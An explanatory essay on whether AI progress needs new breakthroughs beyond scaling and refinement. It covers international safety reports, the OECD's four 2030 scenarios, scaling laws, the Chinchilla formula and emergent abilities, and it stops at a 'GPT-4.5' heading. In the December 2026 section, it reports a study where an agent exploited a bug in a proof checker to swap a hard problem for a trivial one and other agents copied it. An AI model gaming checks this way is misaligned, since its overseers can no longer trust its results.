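# Whether Scaling and Refinement Are Enough for Further AI Progress, or New Research Breakthroughs Are Needed

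## What the question asks

General-purpose AI, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example, can perform a wide variety of tasks, from answering questions and translating to writing software. It has improved quickly in recent years, mostly because developers have trained larger models on more data with more computation and refined existing techniques. AI researchers disagree about whether these methods will lead to much more progress or whether some abilities will require new research breakthroughs.

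The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute for governments. The report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and seventy-five experts contributed. The report uses a few technical terms, which are easiest to learn in the order they come up when developers build a model.

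### How a model is made and used

Almost every general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Developers choose the architecture, meaning the broad kinds of calculation the network performs, and training sets the weights. This approach, in which layered networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is called deep learning.

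Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound. In an example from Privitera and colleagues, the model gets the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. At first it guesses at random, but the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error, and the guesses improve over billions or trillions of examples. The average prediction error is called the loss. Knowing some chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so the weights come to encode a good deal of general knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers measure the work in elementary arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") and call the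 total "compute".

A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, they can also come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code works.

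Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to requests. It does not change the model's weights, so the model cannot later use something it worked out in an earlier request unless someone saves it in a note the model can read or trains the model again. Continual learning means learning lasting skills and facts during use, as people do.

Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more computation on a problem. Many recent models do this by writing out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model that replied immediately answered "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Developers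 also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a programming environment to make agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

### Scaling, refinement and breakthrough

Scaling means using more compute, more data and larger models in training, or more computation when a model answers. The original transformer of 2017, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, learned from around two billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By 2023, according to Privitera and colleagues, developers were using over three trillion, about 1,500 times as many. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments, help developers plan such increases by predicting the loss or another score from the resources used.

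Refinement means improving known techniques step by step without replacing the basic approach. For example, engineers extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from a few pages to whole books and large software projects while keeping the same kind of model. Much refinement improves algorithmic efficiency, which is how well a model performs for a given amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperforms it on a range of tests.

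A research breakthrough is a new idea that gives AI an ability that more resources and refinement would not have given it. Deep learning is a fair example. Researchers had long tried to write rules for computers to recognise objects or translate sentences, but adding more rules brought little progress. Networks that learned from examples did much better.

The "would not have" in that definition is a counterfactual claim. Few people would dispute it for deep learning, but it causes most of the difficulty in applying the definition to newer ideas.

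### The question as experts put it in 2024

Privitera and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether AI progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. They tied this disagreement to whether continued scaling and refinement would be enough to bring rapid progress and fix faults such as unreliability and factual error, or whether AI needed new research breakthroughs before its abilities could advance substantially. In a later chapter, they put this key question more bluntly, asking whether the approach is "fundamentally limited".

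They described two camps. Optimists about current methods see real gains in understanding and reasoning over the preceding years, beyond the higher test scores. They think that with substantially more compute "and perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", similar progress could lead to systems that perform at a broadly human level or beyond on most cognitive tasks. The paper cited for this view is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio himself.

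Sceptics hold that deep learning lacks components of intelligence that scale alone will not supply. One is causal reasoning, which means knowing what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as what tends to occur together. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but holding up the needle would not prevent the storm. Another is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. A third is abstraction from little data. A child can learn the rule of a simple game from a couple of rounds, while a network may need a great many examples. Sceptics also doubt that current systems have flexible world models, which are internal representations of how things behave that a system can use to predict what will happen, even in new situations. Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun are the main researchers cited for these criticisms.

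If the sceptics are right, human-level AI needs "significant conceptual breakthroughs", probably from outside current deep learning. Privitera and colleagues add that such breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable. Even after a breakthrough, the industry's existing infrastructure and habits could hinder its use at scale, so human-level AI could take many years.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because the optimists allow for new ideas if they are moderate, and the sceptics can accept that each generation of models improves on the last. The 2024 document calls the views "not necessarily incompatible".

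### Two senses of "enough"

Neither camp quite answers the question, which was about rapid progress. Both answer in terms of human-level performance, which is one reason their views can coexist.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates the question of whether AI progress will continue on its current trajectory from the question of whether that trajectory leads to artificial general intelligence. Current methods can be enough to sustain the pace of progress without being enough to reach general intelligence, or they can be enough to reach it but only at a slower pace.

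Someone who says only that "scaling is enough" could mean that current methods are enough for rapid progress or that they are enough to eventually reach human level in everything, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Current methods might keep improving AI quickly at mathematics, programming and anything else where a computer can check the answer, but never produce a system that picks up an unfamiliar job the way an apprentice does. Or they might already contain everything human-level AI requires, but reach it slowly because chips, electricity or data run short.

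The answer also depends on the goal, which is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI differ. In the glossary of the 2024 document, AGI equals or surpasses human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Sarma and colleagues mean systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work, in many different fields. The optimists' claim, as reported in 2024, covered *most* cognitive tasks. If current methods can't produce even one human ability, they won't match people at everything. They might still match people at most things, unless many jobs depend on the missing ability, as they do on continual learning.

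The full edition that followed in January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), more clearly frames the question as one about a destination. It describes a disagreement over whether developers can reach broadly human-level AI on most cognitive tasks by scaling and by "refining and combining existing techniques". The word "combining" is new in this edition, and it makes the optimists' position easier to defend, since a large share of new ideas in any field are combinations of old ones.

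### Where refinement ends

The transformer is the obvious test. Before 2017, the leading translation programs used recurrence (reading a sentence word by word while keeping a running summary) or convolution (combining neighbouring words). The best of them also used attention, which weighs how much each word of the original matters to the word the program is producing. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence and convolution. In English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier systems by over 2 points on BLEU, a standard score of closeness to human translations. It also took much less time to train because more of its calculations could run in parallel.

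By this account, the step was a very good refinement. Attention, an existing component, took over more of the processing, and translation got better and cheaper. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on translation software, gives a similar account and describes the step as "a natural line of investigation" once attention existed.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, argue that the transformer introduced a new principle of inference and a new paradigm, where others see only a "quantitative expansion" of deep learning. Training fixes some of a transformer's operations in advance, but during inference, parts of the network also compute numbers from the input text that serve as weights for other parts. They see the new principle in this ability to build some processing steps afresh for each input. They concede that earlier designs also had weights that changed with the input, and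 that the first transformer did not yet have the capabilities of its descendants, which came with years of further development and scaling. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, likewise treat the transformer's arrival as one of the rare transitions that interrupt long periods of refinement.

Everyone in this argument has the facts right, but they disagree about whether recurrent networks would have matched transformers if they had received the same money and years of tuning.

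Reasoning training is harder still to classify. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through long chains of thought before answering. Researchers already knew that models did better when told to "think step-by-step", and reinforcement learning was already a routine part of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* refers to "the discovery of o1" and, in the same sentence, to a "more effective scaling method". Nine months later Bengio's foreword to the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* credited "new training techniques" with enabling step-by-step reasoning. The 2026 edition puts both changes that save compute and changes that enable "qualitatively new capabilities" under one heading, algorithmic advances. That grouping is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish between the two answers to the 2024 question.

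The answer can depend on where the line between refinement and breakthrough is drawn. If reasoning training was a refinement, optimists can claim every gain from it, but if it was a breakthrough, sceptics can cite the same gains as proof that larger pretraining runs were not enough and a new idea was needed. Two people could agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2030, and on how it got there, and still disagree about whether current methods sufficed.

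If AI needs a breakthrough, it follows that progress will take a long while only if breakthroughs are rare. They are rare if the word covers only changes as large as deep learning or, arguably, the transformer. If it also covers o1, breakthroughs are more common, well-funded companies are looking for the next one, and AI could need it and still progress rapidly. It is easy to use the broader definition when arguing that AI needs a breakthrough and the narrower one when estimating how long a breakthrough takes to arrive.

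The same ambiguity exists among sceptics. Sarma and colleagues use "paradigm shift advocates" for everyone who accepts deep learning as a foundation but thinks that AGI requires significant work beyond scaling. Some of these people expect targeted changes to be enough, such as a better architecture or a way to join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, while others expect far more radical departures from present methods. All of them would say that scaling and refinement are not enough, but a researcher who is waiting for one better architecture has more in common with an optimist who allows for "moderate conceptual innovations" than with a sceptic who thinks the field needs to rethink most of what it does.

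## The trajectories experts consider plausible

Governments asking whether AI needs a breakthrough mostly want to know how fast it will improve. The international reports that Bengio chaired, published in May 2024 and January 2025, both found expert support for three possibilities in the coming years: slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

### Slow, rapid and extremely rapid

Neither report defines these paces numerically or lists what AI could do at the end of each. The paces are easier to understand as sets of assumptions about scaling, refinement, breakthroughs and AI's contribution to AI research. The reports discuss those topics separately, so matching them to the three paces requires some inference.

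Progress is slow if extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, or if developers can't get enough of them. Refinement still helps in places, but faults such as unreliability on long tasks remain until somebody has a new idea. According to Bengio's 2024 interim report, general-purpose AI had seen few major conceptual breakthroughs in recent years, and the transformer was perhaps still the most significant. A need for more breakthroughs could hold AI back even while scaling brings rapid progress in some areas. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that some new algorithms show their full benefit only in large training runs, so a researcher who tries one on a small model could easily overlook its value.

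The rapid-progress scenario assumes that resources will keep growing at recent rates and keep producing new AI abilities. In the January 2025 projections, compared with the largest models of 2023, developers would train some models with roughly 100 times as much compute at the end of 2026 and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Algorithmic efficiency would rise about threefold a year. This trajectory does not require a breakthrough, although one could help sustain it.

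Extremely rapid progress would require something to speed up the rate of improvement. In both reports, the most likely cause is AI's help with AI research. Developers already used AI to write code, select training data and help design chips, and better AI could do more of this work, so the next generation would arrive sooner. In 2024, Bengio's team wrote only that the effect becomes harder to predict as AI improves, and in 2025 they wrote that it had still "received little study". A sudden conceptual leap could also speed up progress. Statistical studies of past test scores suggest that such leaps are unlikely but can't rule them out.

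The 2024 edition reported that experts supported each trajectory, and the 2025 edition strengthened this to "both expert opinions and available evidence." Three incompatible futures can't all be likely, so this is best read as meaning that the evidence ruled out none of them.

Bengio's team finished writing the report on 5 December 2024. Before they published it, OpenAI released early results for o3, the successor to o1, including a high score on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, in which he took the results as evidence that the pace of AI progress might stay high or even accelerate.

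### Four scenarios for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has since described the possible futures in much more detail. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on this work.

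Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and used standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces that could speed up or slow progress. They also extrapolated trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The information on AI abilities runs to October 2025.

They assign no probabilities, because they consider the uncertainty too great. Listing four scenarios therefore doesn't imply that each has a one-in-four chance, or that the middle two are likelier than the extremes. They conclude only that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them. The 2026 safety report isn't independent confirmation, because seven of the nine interviewees also had roles in it, Bengio as chair and six others as senior advisers.

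The scenarios describe AI's level in nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on each.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. It knows a great deal and does short, clearly specified tasks, but it still invents facts and needs people to supply context and check its work. Training methods have stopped producing gains, or money, chips or data have run short, and nobody has found another innovation like the transformer. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

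In the Progress Slows trajectory, AI becomes "markedly more capable" than in 2025. It can do researcher-level work on well-structured problems in mathematics and science, and usefully assist with computer tasks that take a person hours or days. It remains weak at learning new skills after training. Larger models and more reasoning training still bring gains, but these are smaller than developers hoped, which discourages investors. Antibiotic research slowed in a similar way after researchers discovered many drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s, because existing methods had already found the easy ones.

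If progress continued at its recent pace, AI in 2030 would be able to carry out many fully digital professional projects that would take a person about a month. People would set the goals and limits. AI would learn on the job to some extent, through very large context windows, databases of key facts and frequent automated retraining. Some robots would work outside factories and warehouses. Developers could reach this point by extending existing methods or making new breakthroughs. Moore's law is an example of similarly steady progress, with the computing power of chips doubling roughly every two years for five decades.

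In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work. It pursues broad goals, revises them when circumstances change and keeps learning. Robots still lag behind people in most jobs they weren't built for. Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's growing contribution to AI development all speed up progress. A comparable case is DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

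Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of task that AI would complete more than half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert needs:

| Kind of task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |
| Challenging mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | over a month | over a month |
| Navigating real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over a month |
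| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over a month |
| Driving without human intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so each day in these figures is a full 24 hours of work. The 24 days for software engineering are therefore 576 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks.

The software estimates start from tasks of 137 minutes, with task length doubling every seven months. In the Progress Continues scenario, that doubling time stays the same. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops growing. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before in Progress Slows, and 10% less time in Progress Accelerates.

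Under the last assumption, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on, so infinitely many of them would fit into 70 months (7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70). No real technology could follow that curve to its end. A small change in the percentage also moves the dates by years, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the abilities in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doublings did not speed up.

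The slow trajectory in the earlier reports covers both Progress Stalls and Progress Slows. Their rapid trajectory corresponds to Progress Continues, and their extremely rapid one to Progress Accelerates. Bengio and colleagues group them in much the same way, writing that progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This makes "slow" a very broad category, ranging from no progress at all to AI that does a researcher's mathematics.

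None of this answers the question of whether AI needs a breakthrough, since Progress Continues can happen with or without one.

### The scenarios against AI in December 2026

A little over a year after the OECD's cut-off date, AI has already passed some of these descriptions of 2030, but very unevenly.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. It has passed the level described in Progress Stalls, where it solves some university-level problems but struggles with new ones, and the level in Progress Slows, where it matches a researcher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions AI proofs that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and that a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers is true. Human experts had not managed to prove either. In mathematics, at least, AI now fits the Progress Continues description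 of outclassing experts at structured reasoning. The proofs also count as creative problem-solving, but they are little evidence of how well AI does open-ended creative work, such as writing stories, where the OECD found it weakest.

Software is close behind. AI translated the 500,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer translating 1,000 lines a day would need 500 working days. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an intruder more control over a computer, and drafted repairs. On the OECD's Progress Continues curve, the length of tasks AI can complete would by now have doubled twice, from 137 minutes to about nine hours. These projects are far bigger than nine-hour tasks, and bigger than the 24-day tasks the curve reaches in 2030.

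AI has finished projects of the size that Progress Continues describes, but a few celebrated examples don't establish a success rate. The OECD's figures require AI to succeed more than half the time, and the written description of Progress Continues calls for high reliability. Genewein and colleagues also point out that such feats are possible only at steep cost.

Today's AI has only part of the autonomy described in Progress Continues, where AI works with little supervision inside limits that people set. Agents now have the persistence this requires and pursue goals for long stretches, but people can't yet count on them to respect the limits. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some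 agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

The evidence on factual accuracy and memory fits the Progress Slows scenario better. Genewein and colleagues report that invented facts are less of a problem in newer models, but still list them among the faults that might require major changes. Continual learning remains an open problem, though models now look up stored information much more than they used to, which is one of the ways the OECD expected AI to manage without continual learning.

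There is less evidence on vision, social skills and robots. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image and to reason about physical space. Genewein and colleagues exclude progress in robotics, and none of the feats they list involves robots or live conversation. In the OECD's Progress Stalls and Progress Slows scenarios, the scores for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at their 2024 levels, so AI could make almost no progress in these areas and still match both scenarios.

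Hobbs and colleagues anticipated some unevenness and described variants of each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", systems handle long tasks and produce creative work but tend to fail when they must learn something new and retain it. In "Digital-Only AI", they do well at computer tasks but poorly at physical ones. AI in December 2026 looks more like a mixture of these two than like any of the four main scenarios.

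Even if AI surpasses the capabilities that a scenario describes for 2030, it could still follow that scenario's trajectory. Progress in mathematics and programming did not stop at the 2025 level, but it could still stop at the 2027 level. Hobbs and colleagues mention a rapid advance until 2027 followed by a plateau as one possibility.

### Scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes

The OECD's pathways mix scaling with new ideas, while Genewein and colleagues treat the two separately. Their paper, first published in June 2026 and later updated with results from the autumn, covers the period between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four routes that developers could follow at the same time: scaling, paradigm shifts, groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Many of the obstacles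 on these routes also apply before AGI.

Developers could run short of the good training data, electricity, chips or investment they need to keep scaling. Moving data between thousands of chips could also become slower than the calculations. It is unclear how much each increase in scale improves ability. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think scaling could be enough if developers can sustain it for long enough. If there were millions of human-level AI systems, each running many times faster than today, it would be hard to deny that together they were superintelligent.

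That argument starts from human-level AI, so it can't show that scaling will produce the first such system. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the standard recipe of pretraining, post-training and inference scaling is insufficient to reach that level. Researchers are trying to add the missing abilities, including continual learning, better memory and sound decision-making in changing environments.

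Genewein and colleagues classify these additions as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, though the need for them seems to support the sceptics. They do so because a large community is already working on the additions with the most advanced models. But the number of people looking for an idea is a poor guide to how new it will be, so continual learning could still need a research breakthrough.

Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture, chips that imitate biological neurons, or pretraining based on reinforcement learning. The main obstacle on this route is that nobody can forecast such changes. Researchers can fit curves to the history of scaling, but they have no comparable record for predicting an idea that breaks with existing methods.

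One reason AI might need such a shift is what the paper calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people needed centuries of measurement and experiment to develop the theory, so the example may show more about learning from text alone than about neural networks.

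The other two routes also have difficulties. A company gains from employing people with different skills, and it is unclear whether many copies of one model would gain as much from working together. Persuasive errors could also spread among the copies. AI that improves AI needs a fast, reliable way to test whether each change helps, and nobody has one for general abilities beyond the human level. It would also have to wait for experiments to finish, and there is no past case to help predict how the process would unfold.

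### How soon a breakthrough could come

The routes affect one another. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue paradigm shifts more intensely if scaling stops producing gains. A slowdown could therefore make the next breakthrough come sooner.

The OECD's historical parallels had different outcomes when existing methods ran out. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. In DNA sequencing, the parallel for the fastest scenario, new methods arrived and costs fell faster than before, so even that progress depended on breakthroughs.

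Breakthroughs are rare, as sceptics who expect a long wait usually point out, but one could still come soon. Suppose that breakthroughs of the necessary kind arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of at least one in the next three years is then 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, and an early one could leave governments with little warning. Nobody knows the real rate, and more than one breakthrough might be necessary. Going by the past, Hobbs and colleagues think it may be reasonable to expect further innovations on the level of the transformer within five years.

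The better argument for a long wait is that a new idea also has to spread through an industry built around existing chips, software and habits. Reasoning training spread quickly, with the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI announced o1. However, both companies could apply the technique to the kind of model they already had. An architecture that ran badly on existing chips would probably take much longer to catch on, even if it were the right one.

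## Experiments on scaling pretraining

Forecasts of rapid progress assume that more compute will keep producing better models. Researchers can test part of this assumption by training models of many sizes under controlled conditions and measuring the loss of each. These experiments provide some of the most precise evidence in the dispute, but loss measures a model's abilities only indirectly.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate", does the same for each token in a test text and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one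 that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

### How researchers find a scaling law

To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of fairly small models, varying the model size, the amount of text or the compute and keeping the rest of the training setup the same. They plot the losses, fit a curve and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger run.

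For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (mostly connection weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying a resource by a given factor always cut loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, provided there was enough text. Using ten times the compute, divided well between model size and text, cut it by about 11%. It made little difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

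OpenAI soon relied on the curve to build GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. gwern recalls in *scaling hypothesis* that many people expected the extra size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, but the benefits continued as OpenAI had forecast. Unexpectedly, GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test, in which researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Sarma and colleagues reasonably count scaling laws among the inputs to AI forecasts that carry "genuine predictive signal".

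### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Accordingly, the largest models of the next two years were trained on too little text by later standards.

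In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to divide compute between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one group of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The smallest models had too little capacity and the largest trained on too little text, so an intermediate size gave the lowest loss. They repeated this for nine amounts of compute and found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases.

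Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step and usually shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues did not match the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, which made models trained on less text look worse than they were.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. The gain came from refinement alone, by splitting the same compute differently between parameters and text. For two years, developers had relied on a well-fitted scaling law that implied a worse split.

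Their formula for loss is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to the limited text. The constants A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their experiments that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

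For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4 ÷ (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the text penalty is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a run with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
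|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

More resources can reduce only the two penalties, and each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves their sum. The sum is 0.25 for Chinchilla, 0.12 after the first increase and 0.06 after the second.

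The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data points recovered from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants still support increasing model size and training text together, and still predict that a hundred times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a little more than half.

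However, the correction raises E from 1.69 to 1.82. The corrected fit therefore rules out a loss of 1.81 at any scale, while the original fit, to nearly the same experiments, predicts that loss for the 700-billion-parameter model. The curve predicts the results of the next large run well, but it is unreliable for estimating where improvement ends.

### Why both camps can cite the curve

Optimists can point out that the formula has no point at which more compute stops reducing loss, since each hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss. Sceptics can reply that the first hundredfold increase lowers loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, while using a hundred times as much compute. Both are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much a small fall in loss is worth.

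A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step of a calculation, and that a larger model assigns the correct step a probability of 90%, up from 10%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.002 (ln 9 ÷ 1,000), but it now usually gets the calculation right. However, a model could lower its loss by much more than that just by memorising place names.

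*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains one attempt to convert loss into ability. If E is the true unpredictability of human writing, the reducible loss measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge trying to tell a person's writing from the model's. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs evidence totaling 4.6 (ln 100). With the original constants, that takes about 19 tokens for Chinchilla and about 37 for a model with a hundred times the compute. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text that can pass as human.

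This conversion is very discouraging for science papers, which are thousands of tokens long. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. This figure is better read as an upper limit on the cost of scientific ability than as an estimate of it, because useful science doesn't have to be statistically indistinguishable from human writing. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, for far less money.

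A scaling law also applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. If researchers improve the architecture or the training text, the constants change and they have to fit a new curve. They therefore can't conclude from a smooth curve that AI needs no new ideas, or from a flattening one that refinement can no longer help.

### From loss to ability

Researchers who can predict a model's loss still need to know which abilities the model will have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger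 ones, so researchers could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

If abilities can emerge without warning as models scale, optimists can argue that a missing ability may appear with the next increase in scale, and sceptics that no scaling curve gives reason to expect it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way researchers score the tests creates most of the jumps. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. The model improves steadily at predicting each digit, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

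When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

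This explains many jumps convincingly, and Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that small models' probabilities for the right answers were improving before their scores did. But all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a program that is 90% correct may not run. To forecast such a score, a researcher still needs to know which smoothly changing measure to track and how to convert it into a success rate on the whole task.

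Some abilities may really appear only past a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when scored with continuous metrics.

Forecasts of test scores have improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, without using loss as an intermediate step. With a fixed ratio of text to parameters, the fit was accurate and predicted the results of larger runs better than the previous method. This helps with abilities that already have a test on which small models score at least slightly above chance, but much less with abilities that nobody has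 thought to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss in OpenAI's recent models.

### GPT-4.5

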